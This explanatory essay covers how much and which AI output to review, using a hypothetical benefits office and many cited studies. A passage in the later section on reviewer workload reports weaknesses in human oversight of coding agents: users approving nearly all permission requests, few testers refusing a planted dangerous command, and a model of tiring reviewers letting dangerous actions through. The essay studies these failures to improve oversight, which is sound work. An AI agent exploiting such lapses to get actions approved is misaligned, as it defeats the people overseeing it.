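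Auditing 10% of 1,000 decisions can barely distinguish a good system from a poor one. With 100,000 decisions, the same audit rate gives a very precise estimate but takes 1,000 hours a week.

Election officials face the same choice when they check machine counts by hand. In *Percentage-based versus SAFE Vote Tabulation Auditing*, McCarthy, Stanislevic and colleagues (2007) compared auditing 60 precincts with auditing 10% of a jurisdiction's precincts. They assumed that 8% of all precincts in the jurisdiction had miscounts. The audit of 60 had at least a 99% chance of including a miscounted precinct, whatever the jurisdiction's size. The 10% audit had less than a 60% chance in a jurisdiction with 100 precincts, where it covered 10. In a jurisdiction with 1,000 precincts, it covered 100 but did little better than the audit of 60.

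Auditing 60 precincts is not always enough. In a close race, miscounts in far fewer than 8% of precincts could change the winner, so the audit has to be larger. The right number depends on the smallest problem worth finding, so the benefits office needs to decide what error rate it could not accept before it settles on 200 reviews.

For SNAP, the US food benefit programme, eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling* requires a state with fewer than 10,000 cases in an average month to review at least 300 active cases a year. The minimum rises to 2,400 at 60,000 cases and then stays there, so a state with a million cases needs no more reviews than one with 60,000. A state can reduce the 2,400 to 1,020 if it agrees not to challenge its measured error rate because the sample was too small. The lower minimum for small states is a concession to cost, and it makes their estimates less precise. For a simple error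 rate of 10%, 300 reviews give a margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way, compared with 1.2 points for 2,400.

The percentage reviewed does matter when the sample is a large part of a small population. Seheult, Otteson and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach*, describe a Mayo Clinic laboratory where technologists use AI to look for traces of leukaemia that remain after treatment. A missed case is hard to notice, so each month experts re-examine 14 randomly chosen cases that the laboratory reported as negative. That makes 84 of about 444 in six months, and the laboratory investigates if more than one is wrong.

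In the first six months, the experts found one error in the 84 negative results they reviewed. The laboratory could therefore be 95% confident that at least 95% of its 444 negative results were correct. If the 84 had come from a much larger population, the upper limit on the error rate would have been 5.5%, too high to support that claim. Even if 95% of the results were correct, as many as 22 of the 444 could be missed cases, so 14 reviews a month provide only a loose check on results that patients and doctors rely on.

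### When volume grows tenfold

A fixed number of reviews can keep measuring a growing system while correcting a shrinking share of its errors. Suppose 2% of the office's decisions are wrong and reviewers recognise 90% of the errors they see (their catch rate). The week's 10,000 decisions then contain 200 errors. On average, the sample includes 4 of them, and reviewers correct 3.6.

Now suppose claims rise to 100,000 a week and the error rate stays at 2%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that expected failures grow in proportion to volume, so the office can now expect 2,000 errors a week. The 200 reviews still correct 3.6 of them on average. The share of errors corrected, which equals coverage times the catch rate, falls from 1.8% to 0.18%. To keep it at 1.8%, the office would need 2,000 reviews a week, or 200 hours.

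The estimate of the error rate stays as precise as before without extra reviews. A percentage quota therefore makes sense for an office that wants to correct a constant share of errors, but a fixed number of reviews is enough to estimate the error rate.

Even for measurement, though, the office may want more reviews as it grows. If it judges the system by how many people it harms, the old precision may no longer be good enough. An interval from 0.8% to 5.0% means about 80 to 500 wrong decisions at the original volume, but about 800 to 5,000 after the increase. The wrong refusals of people who changed their name now affect 100 claimants a week instead of 10, and the office still sees any of them in only 18% of weeks.

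The 90% catch rate also makes the estimated error rate too low. Reviewers find errors in 1.8% of decisions on average when the true figure is 2%, and a larger sample tends to bring the estimate closer to 1.8%. Financial auditors call this kind of problem non-sampling risk. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530 Audit Sampling* (2011), the New Zealand text of the international standard, gives failure to recognise an error as an example. One remedy is to check the reviewers' work. For states that choose the smaller SNAP sample, eCFR sets a target of 150 to 400 completed reviews that federal staff must review again.

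### Noticing that the error rate has doubled

An office also needs to know when its system gets worse. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US drug and device regulator, the FDA, had a plan for monitoring after deployment. They argue that organisations should use statistical tests to detect when a system gets worse.

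The benefits office can raise an alarm when the week's 200 reviews contain too many errors. At the normal error rate of 2%, it finds 4 errors a week on average. If the office sets the alarm at 8 or more errors, chance alone triggers it in about 5% of weeks, or two to three times a year.

Suppose the error rate suddenly doubles to 4%. The office then finds 8 errors on average, and the alarm has a 55% chance of going off, which statisticians call the power of the test. In nearly half of such weeks, the alarm does not go off even though the system makes 400 errors instead of 200. If reviewers recognise only 90% of errors, power falls to 43%.

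Lowering the alarm threshold to 7 errors raises power to 69% but more than doubles the false alarms, to 11% of weeks. If each alarm leads to a long investigation, staff may start to ignore them. More reviews can raise power without this increase in false alarms. With 450 reviews and a threshold of 15 errors, power is 80% and false alarms happen in 4% of weeks, but the reviews take 45 hours a week instead of 20.

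The office also gets another chance to detect the higher error rate each week. If the rate stays at 4%, an office with 200 weekly reviews has an 80% chance of at least one alarm within two weeks and a 91% chance within three. Whether that is quick enough depends on how many claims the office handles, because each week at the higher rate adds 200 wrong decisions at 10,000 weekly claims and 2,000 at 100,000. Combining evidence from several weeks can work better than testing each week separately. A gradual rise is harder to detect than a sudden one.

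### Errors that affect one group

Overall figures can hide a problem that affects only some people. Suppose claimants fall into four groups of equal size, such as four regions, and the office reviews 50 decisions from each group every week. If an alarm goes off whenever a group has at least 4 errors, it will give a false alarm for that group in about 2% of weeks. If the group's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the alarm has only a 14% chance of going off in a given week.

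An alarm at 3 errors would raise power to 32%, but each group would have a false alarm in 8% of weeks, and at least one of the four groups would have one in 28% of weeks. If one group's error rate doubles and the others stay at 2%, the overall rate rises only to 2.5%, and the alarm at 8 errors across all 200 reviews goes off in just 13% of weeks. To have 80% power in every group, the office would need 450 reviews from each, or 1,800 in total, nine times its budget.

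The rule of three weakens in the same way when it is applied to one group within the sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule also works for groups such as those defined by age or gender. The office must then count only the reviews from that group, so 50 reviews with no errors put the upper limit on the group's error rate at about 6%. For a group that makes up 5% of claimants, the sample contains about 10 decisions. If all 10 are right, the group's error rate could still be as high as 26%.

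Researchers who audit AI systems for unfairness often run into this limit. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows that a group can be so small that no disparity would be statistically significant. For example, if a system refuses 30% of claims and an audit includes two people from some group, both would be refused 9% of the time by chance alone, so even a 100% refusal rate for that group would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

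In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), researchers introduced a gap of 0.15 between one group's outcomes and everyone else's. Their test confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' health risks, found its largest gaps between groups defined by a combination of two characteristics, such as race and type of insurance. The smallest of these groups had 30 to 45 patients, and the researchers had not planned significance tests for them, so they did not treat the gaps as findings.

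An audit that confirms no problem in a group may therefore have been too small to assess that group. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such groups as unresolved, and publishing group sizes and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. Merging similar groups or collecting more data can help. Where neither is possible, auditors can examine how the system reaches its decisions. For example, if the benefits system misreads documents that show a change of name, an auditor could find the fault in an afternoon by testing a few such documents, while the office's random audit would probably take weeks to include a single case.

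## Which outputs should the reviewers see?

If 2% of the benefits office's 10,000 weekly decisions are wrong, its 200 random reviews include only about 4 of the 200 errors. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for how much review it would take to do better. If the system is right in a share σ of cases, reviewers have a catch rate of c, and the office wants a share p of final decisions to be right, its coverage must be at least

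(p − σ) / ((1 − σ)c)

The office's system is right 98% of the time. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors in the decisions they check, raising accuracy to 99% would require reviewing 56% of all decisions, or about 5,600 a week. Azevedo adds that no way of allocating the work can reduce this minimum, but the formula assumes that the reviewed decisions are wrong as often as the rest. An office that can predict which decisions are likely to be wrong can correct the same number of errors with far fewer reviews.

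### Random and stratified samples

For a simple random sample, the office's software draws 200 of the week's decisions at random, so each has a 2% chance of review. The office needs no theory about where the errors are, so a wrong theory cannot spoil the result.

For a stratified sample, the office divides the decisions into groups and draws at random within each one. Suppose 150 of the 200 errors are among the week's 3,000 refusals and the other 50 are among its 7,000 approvals. A sample in proportion to group size would contain 60 refusals and 140 approvals. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the estimate is most precise when each group's share of the sample is proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation. For a group with error rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.218 for the refusals and 0.084 for the approvals. The office should therefore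 review about 105 refusals and 95 approvals. The standard error of the estimated number of errors is then 88, compared with 99 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need 54 more reviews to be as precise.

Neyman's rule is for measuring errors, and it can be a bad guide to correcting them. If every decision in some group were wrong, that group's standard deviation would be zero and the rule would assign it no reviews.

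The office also has to know the standard deviations before it has done the reviews. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, propose a way to learn them along the way. They consider an organisation that uses AI to predict many quantities, such as the average answer to each question in a survey, and corrects the predictions with human labels. The best number of labels for question q is proportional to

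√(w_q A_q / c_q)

where w_q is the question's importance, c_q is the cost of a label, and A_q is the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. A question with four times the remaining variation should get twice as many labels. After each new label, their method updates its estimate of A_q, adds a margin for uncertainty, and requests the next label where it expects the largest gain per unit of cost. Without the margin, a difficult question whose first few answers happened to agree might never get another label.

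The benefit depends on how much the questions differ. In a simulation with 2,000 labels, the method's expected error was 3.4% above that of the best possible allocation, while the error of equal allocation was 36.4% above it. The method matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer labels in simulations, but only up to 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents. An office whose groups are fairly similar can therefore split its sample evenly without losing much accuracy.

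Ye and colleagues assume that the distribution of answers to each question stays the same and that the AI model doesn't change. If the office replaced its model in June, what it had learned since January about how the answers vary would describe the old model.

### Risk categories

An office that wants to correct errors can send its reviewers the kinds of decision most likely to be wrong or harmful. It lists the categories that need review, identifies the decisions that fall into them, and has people check all or some of those. If the benefits office spends its 200 reviews on refusals alone, it will see about 10 errors a week, compared with 4 in a simple random sample. The office should know that it will then see none of the 50 wrong approvals, though reviewing only refusals may still be reasonable, since a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for food.

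Categories can also come from the system's own record. Azevedo proposes ranking types of task by how uncertain their outcomes are and reviewing the most uncertain first. The priority formula in the paper seems to do the opposite. For a type of task with success rate σ, it is

1 / (σ(1 − σ))

which equals 4 when the system is right half the time and about 101 when it is right 99% of the time. An office that applied the formula literally would start with its most reliable decisions.

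In Azevedo's simulations, prioritising uncertain items and sending them to the right reviewer raised average quality from 0.545 to 0.579. This result combines the two changes, so it does not show how much the priority rule contributed. The simulated reviewers also had a fixed catch rate, and Azevedo did not compare the rule with strong alternatives. Azevedo expects the gain to be negligible where the system is about equally good at everything.

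### Scores and thresholds

Many systems can attach a score to each output that indicates how likely it is to be right. The office can set a confidence threshold and send every decision that scores below it to a reviewer. The number of reviews then depends on the week's claims. If 200 decisions fall below the threshold in a normal week, 300 might after a rise in claims, and the office has no reviewer hours for the extra 100.

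The alternative is to rank all the decisions by their risk of error and review from the top until the 20-hour budget runs out. The cut-off then changes from week to week. In a week with many doubtful claims, a decision that would normally have been in the top 200 goes out unread.

Neither rule requires the scores to be accurate probabilities. A system that reports 95% confidence and is right only 80% of the time can still be useful, as long as its wrong answers tend to get lower scores than its right ones.

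Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, use a threshold to work out how much review an AI agent needs. They start from the reliability that an organisation requires, meaning the share of final results that must be right. If the organisation accepts a share k of the agent's outputs without review, a share a of those are right, and reviewers reach the right answer in a share h of the remaining cases, then reliability is

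R = k × a + (1 − k) × h

The aim is to find the threshold that reaches the required R with the fewest reviews.

The researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence in the answer. They chose each system's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. They assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time.

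Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a reliability of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. If the same rates held for benefit claims as for these audits, the difference would be 960 reviews a week, or 96 hours.

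Coarse confidence scores can waste a lot of review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and no threshold between them met the target on the first half of the cases, so people had to review everything. A threshold can also easily work only on the cases used to choose it, so Chatrath and colleagues aimed five percentage points above each target when they set thresholds. Across a range of targets, 95% of the resulting rules passed the test on new cases, compared with 46% without the margin.

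The results depend heavily on the assumption about reviewers, whose accuracy the study did not measure. The table gives the share of cases that needed review, averaged across all 16 systems and 31 reliability targets.

| Assumed reviewer accuracy | Average share of cases needing review |
|---|---|
| 100% | 38.9% |
| 90% | 53.0% |
| 80% | 76.3% |

Less accurate reviewers correct fewer errors per case, so reaching the same target takes more reviews. At 80% accuracy, 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target required people to review every case. The actual burden could be greater than the table shows, because the study assumes that reviewers are equally accurate whatever the difficulty of the case or the size of their workload. In practice, a threshold sends them the hardest cases, and a heavier workload may tire them. The study also assumes that the agent and the mix of cases stay as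 they were in the test, and Chatrath and colleagues leave the question of when to repeat the test to future work.

Confidence scores and answer categories can work well together. Besides yes and no, the agents could answer that the record lacked the necessary data or that the case was medically ambiguous. Sending all such "indeterminate" answers to reviewers, on top of the confidence threshold, slightly reduced the average share of cases needing review, from 53.0% to 48.9%, although Chatrath and colleagues had expected it to waste effort. This may be because the agents were right in 86% of their "yes" answers but only 34% of their "medically ambiguous" ones, while their average stated confidence fell only from 89% to 80%. The type of answer therefore gave information about errors that the confidence score only partly reflected.

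### Splitting the budget between targeted and random review

Suppose the benefits office gives each decision a risk score, and the 150 highest-scoring decisions contain 30 of the week's 200 errors. The office reviews those 150 and draws its other 50 reviews at random from the remaining 9,850 decisions, which contain 170 errors. If reviewers recognise every error they see, they find 30 errors in the first group and an average of 0.9 in the second. The total of about 31 is almost eight times as many as they would find in a fully random audit.

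Now suppose that a redesigned claim form doubles the system's errors among the 9,850 lower-scoring decisions, from 170 to 340. The score was built before the new form existed, so it does not flag the new errors. Reviewers now find an average of 1.7 errors in the 50 random reviews, up from 0.9. If the office had used all its reviews on high-scoring decisions, it would have missed the increase, because its reviewers would have found as many errors as before while the total number of wrong decisions rose from 200 to 370.

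Fifty random reviews a week are still too few to detect the change reliably. If the office investigates whenever they contain at least 3 errors, it will have a false alarm in about 6% of normal weeks and will detect the doubling in only 25% of the weeks after it happens. With a fully random audit of 200 and a threshold of 8 errors, it would detect the same change in 46% of weeks. The office can compensate by combining several weeks of reviews, but collecting 200 random reviews takes four weeks.

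Random reviews also correct fewer errors than reviews chosen by score. If the next 50 decisions by score are wrong one time in five, like the first 150, reviewing them would correct 10 errors a week, compared with 0.9 for the random reviews. The random reviews therefore leave about nine claimants a week with a wrong decision that the office could have caught. But the confusing form produces 170 extra wrong decisions a week, or 680 over four weeks, and without random reviews the office might not find out until claimants complained. The right split depends on how good the score is and how likely such changes are, but having no random reviews at all is hard to justify.

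### The selective labels problem

The office in this example selected most of its 200 cases for review because they looked wrong, so it finds errors in about 15.5% of them, while the true error rate is 2%. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an organisation has labels only for the cases it selected. Lenders have the same problem because they find out whether someone repays a loan only if they grant it.

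Targeted reviews can also skew retraining, because a system retrained on their labels learns mostly from unusual claims. Azevedo lists selective review as one reason that estimates of the catch rate can be wrong. Errors with high risk scores may be the obvious ones, such as a missing payslip, so reviewers who recognise 90% of them might recognise far fewer of the errors with low scores.

If the office knows each decision's probability of selection, it can correct the estimate by giving each reviewed case a weight of one divided by that probability. The estimated number of errors is then

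Σ 1/π_i

where the sum runs over all the errors that reviewers found and π_i is the probability that the office would select case i. This is known as inverse-probability weighting. It works because an error with selection probability π_i enters the sum with probability π_i and counts 1/π_i when it does, so on average it contributes exactly 1.

In the example, the office was certain to review each of the 150 highest-scoring decisions, so each error found among them counts once. Each of the other 9,850 decisions had a 50 in 9,850 chance of being reviewed, or 1 in 197, so each error found among them counts 197 times. If the targeted reviews find 30 errors and the random ones find 1, the estimate is 30 + 197 = 227 errors, or 2.3% of decisions, which is close to the true total of 200.

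Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate can still be far off in any one week. With no errors among the 50 random reviews, the estimate would be 30, and with two it would be 424. Its standard error is about 181 errors, compared with 99 for a fully random audit. The office can reduce the standard error by making the chance of review rise more gradually with the score, so that decisions with middling scores are more likely to be reviewed than those with the lowest.

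Weighting cannot correct for a selection probability of zero, because the data contain no information about decisions that are never reviewed. If the office reviews only the 200 highest-scoring decisions each week, it will have 10,400 labels after a year. Those labels would be the same whether 170 or 1,700 of the remaining decisions were wrong each week. The office could extrapolate by assuming that errors become rarer as the score falls, but that assumes the score still works, which is one of the things the office needs to check.

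To avoid this, the office should give every decision some chance of review and record the probability when it makes the draw. It also needs to check for decisions that accidentally have no chance of review. For example, its software might leave out claims that staff transferred from another branch. If the office discovers such a gap later, it can still draw a random sample of the old decisions, provided it has kept the records.

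### Learning to defer

A risk score indicates where the system is likely to be wrong, but reviewers may find the same cases difficult. Suppose the office has time to review one of two claims. On the first, the system has a 70% chance of being right and a caseworker has a 72% chance. On the second, the chances are 85% and 99%. A confidence threshold would send the caseworker the first claim, where review would raise the chance of a correct decision by 2 percentage points, even though it would raise it by 14 on the second.

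Learning to defer trains a system to take this into account. The system estimates how likely the AI and each available person are to be right about a case, and gives the case to whichever of them is most likely to be right. When a case goes to a person, they usually decide it themselves instead of checking a finished decision. Without limits on workload, this rule can fail in practice, because if one caseworker is better than the AI and all her colleagues at everything, she is sent all 10,000 claims.

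Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, added such limits in a method called DeCCaF. It has three steps:

1. A model estimates how likely each case is to be fraud, and so how likely an automatic decision is to be right.
2. Another model learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to be right about each kind of case. It needs only one analyst's decision per past case, whereas earlier methods generally needed every analyst to judge every case.
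3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once. It maximises the expected number of correct decisions, giving more weight to costlier errors, while keeping each person within their limit for the day.

The researchers train the first model on all kinds of cases, including those it will probably pass to a person. Some other methods let the AI specialise in the cases it keeps. An AI trained this way has to decide cases it never learned to handle if several analysts are off sick.

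Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on simulated applications for bank accounts, about 1% of which were fraudulent. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these between the AI and nine simulated analysts with different strengths. They report that it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. They do not specify the comparison, but the figure best matches their detailed results against a rival learning-to-defer method. DeCCaF did significantly better than that rival in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where wrongly rejecting an honest customer had a very low cost, it did no better than assigning cases at random. In that scenario, its model of the analysts failed to predict which of their decisions were likely to be right.

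Simple rules can also beat learning to defer. *FiFAR* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark, simulated a team of 50 fraud analysts with daily limits and absences. In one scenario, the analysts could take up to a fifth of each batch of 250 applications and nobody was absent. Sending them the cases the AI was least certain about gave a loss of 753, compared with 780 for two versions of learning to defer and 918 for the AI alone. An office with few past reviews per caseworker may therefore be better off with a simple score, since it has little data on who is good at what.

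DeCCaF allows for changes in how many cases each analyst can take, but it assumes that an analyst's accuracy on a given kind of case doesn't change with the number of cases already reviewed. The method also creates selective labels. The simulated analysts saw only flagged applications, and a real bank using the method this way would learn nothing from its analysts' work about fraud that the first model missed. An analyst who gets the hardest flagged cases may also look worse than colleagues with easier ones. Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide data for retraining as people's behaviour changes.

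### Reviewing part of a case

The office can also save time by choosing which parts of a case a person checks. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies this using peer review of scientific papers. An AI model scores ten aspects of a paper, such as its originality and clarity, and people assess only a few of them. A statistical model then combines all the scores to predict the average rating the reviewers gave the paper.

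Under a linear model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is how much the human score varies in ways the AI's score cannot predict, multiplied by how strongly that unpredictable part affects the final rating. A large gap between the AI's score and the person's does not by itself justify asking a person. If the AI always rates clarity two points too high, the office can subtract two points. A person is more useful where the AI gives nearly every paper the same score but reviewers' scores vary.

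Tan and colleagues tested the rule on up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. Human scores on three of the ten aspects predicted the final rating almost as well as scores on all ten, with an average error within 0.013 points. The best three aspects were the same for every paper, so in this case there was no need to choose them for each one.

If each part of a benefit claim took equal time to check, reviewing three of its ten parts would take 1.8 minutes instead of 6, and the office's 20 hours would cover 667 claims instead of 200. The study does not show that this would work with real reviewers, because the researchers used a language model to extract the human scores from reviews by people who had been asked to assess the whole paper, not just three aspects of it. Someone who checks only the income figures on a claim may miss an error that is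 obvious from the rest of the file. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are probably optimistic.

The rule also assumes that the AI's scores, the human scores and the final rating are still related as they were in past cases. The office could not check this for the seven parts that people no longer reviewed, because it would have no new human scores for them. To check this, it would need people to review all ten parts in a random sample of claims. It could also require a person to check certain parts of every reviewed claim, such as the legal grounds for a refusal, even if the AI has assessed them reliably so far.

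## Do reviewers stay accurate as their workload grows?

The examples so far have mostly assumed that reviewers recognise 90% of the errors they see, however many cases they review. If reviewers rush or tire, this catch rate falls, and extra reviews may not correct any more errors. Suppose the benefits office, where 2% of decisions are wrong, doubles its reviews from 200 to 400 a week but keeps to its 20 hours, so each review takes 3 minutes instead of 6. The sample now contains 8 errors on average instead of 4, but if the catch rate falls from 90% to 45%, reviewers still correct an average of only 3.6 a week.

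The office's measurements also become less reliable. Its reviewers used to find errors in 1.8% of the decisions they checked and now find them in 0.9%, so the system seems to have improved even though only the reviewing has changed.

### Less time per case

Some of the best evidence on review time comes from the US patent examiners mentioned earlier. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used data on 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through a series of promotions. Each promotion cuts the time allowed per application by roughly 10 to 15%. An examiner of compound tools, for example, gets 19.7 hours per application at a junior grade and 10.2 at the top grade.

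As patent examiners' time roughly halved, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. They searched less and became less likely to reject an application as obvious, a rejection that takes especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. The additional patents seem to have been weaker, since owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less.

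The study compares each examiner with their own earlier record, so the rise in grant rates after promotion cannot be explained by lenient examiners being promoted more often. Applications within a technology group are also assigned to examiners roughly at random. The last two promotions reduce supervision as well as review time, and less supervision could raise the grant rate by itself, but the earlier promotions reduce only review time.

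Frakes and Wasserman's study of patent examiners does not directly measure how often examiners catch bad applications, because nobody knows which applications deserved refusal. Instead, they assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. The default also matters, because examiners must grant a patent unless they can give a reason to refuse it. Reviewers of AI outputs face a similar default if they can approve with one click but have to explain a rejection in writing.

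Some of the effect may wear off. In a separate comment on their results, Frakes and Wasserman note that an examiner's grant rate falls the longer they stay at a grade, perhaps because they learn to work within the shorter time. They suggest phasing in each cut in review time over a year. It is unclear how far this applies to a benefits office, where review time falls from 6 minutes to 3 rather than from 20 hours to 10.

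### Fatigue and habit

Coding agents provide more recent data, because many of them ask for the user's permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. The two figures are not fully comparable, since users may reject a plan simply because they want something else.

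Anthropic also ran an experiment with a known right answer. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. People who approve without reading may also get through more requests, in which case part of the decline reflects which testers reached the fiftieth request. Even so, the early figure of 17% is far below the 90% assumed for the benefits office.

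Many users deal with the number of permission requests by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used a mode that skips them or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. This seems to become more common with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic data showing that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and grant more autonomy over time.

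Reviewers may check requests less closely for reasons other than growing trust. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything. In 31, including some of the same cases, the request was uninformative. For example, it might name a script without showing what the script would do. Reading those requests more carefully would not have helped much.

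### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers tire, sending them more cases could let more errors through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for an AI agent whose actions pass through an automatic guard. The guard gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to a person. The chance that this person recognises a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of actions they have reviewed so far:

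r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here C is the number of cases the reviewer can handle before starting to tire. If C is 25, the reviewer recognises every dangerous action among the first 25 cases. Their reliability then falls to 50% by the 50th case and 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

Turan applied this to 125 coding-agent actions, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A dangerous action gets through if the guard never escalates it or if a tired reviewer approves it. Escalating more actions reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second.

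| Cases before the reviewer tires (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When C is 25, 42% of the dangerous actions get through if the guard escalates 64% of all actions, and 57% get through if it escalates everything. The extra escalations mostly waste the reviewer's attention, because they tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous actions arrive.

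Turan's simulation used 125 actions and no human reviewers, and the shape of its result comes from its assumption about fatigue, as Turan acknowledges. If reliability stayed at 100%, escalating every action would let nothing through. Turan also chose mostly difficult actions, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, as Turan assumed, but they started at about 17%, not 100%.

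The result also depends on the order of the cases. In Turan's formula, a review can only affect later reviews. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding less risky ones at the end would not reduce the number already caught. The reviewer would still recognise at least a fifth of any dangerous actions among those added, so escalating everything would again be the best policy. Someone supervising an agent has to take its actions as they come, but the benefits office can sort a day's decisions by risk before review starts.

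The formula leaves out recovery, so under it a reviewer is no more accurate after a break than before. To base a workload cap on a curve like this, an office would have to measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes over a shift.

### Automation bias

Even fresh reviewers can also miss errors because of automation bias. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, even though they had the information to notice. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it.

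The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers would correct a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one to hire or lend to in each pair. One group decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

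Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those who used the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but did not reduce bias by nationality. In its summary of the study, the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

However, even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, these overseers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice. An AI can evidently shift a group's decisions even if its members often ignore it.

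The payment scheme may have contributed. Participants earned more when the applicant they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Twelve choices are unlikely to have exhausted anyone, so a lighter workload would probably not have changed the result.

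### Confident reviewers who miss errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined where a review goes wrong. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a defect that the checks did not detect. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

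Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, or 79%, they rated their confidence that the code was fine at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor measure of how much they miss.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks on the code. But in only 35 did a targeted test or inspection produce evidence that could reveal the defect, and in 5 of those they failed to recognise what it meant. In one task, for example, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A log showing that a reviewer ran a test is weak evidence of a good review unless someone looks at what the test could have found.

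Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This comparison probably exaggerates how much extra time improves reviews, because people who found a defect also needed time to fix it.

### Rare errors and better systems

People tend to miss more of what they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Naito describes the same problem among reviewers of AI outputs, who check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of those that remain.

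Results from Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that attention can fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference is large, but the evidence is weak because only six people contributed to the second figure.

A more accurate system can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose the benefits office had enough staff to review all 10,000 weekly decisions. If the system made 200 errors and reviewers caught 90% of them, 20 wrong decisions would get through. If a better system made only 100 errors, but reviewers became less alert and caught 70% of them, 30 would get through. More wrong decisions get through whenever the share of errors that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. The 70% is only an illustration,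 and if reviewers still caught more than 80% of the errors, claimants would be better off with the new system.

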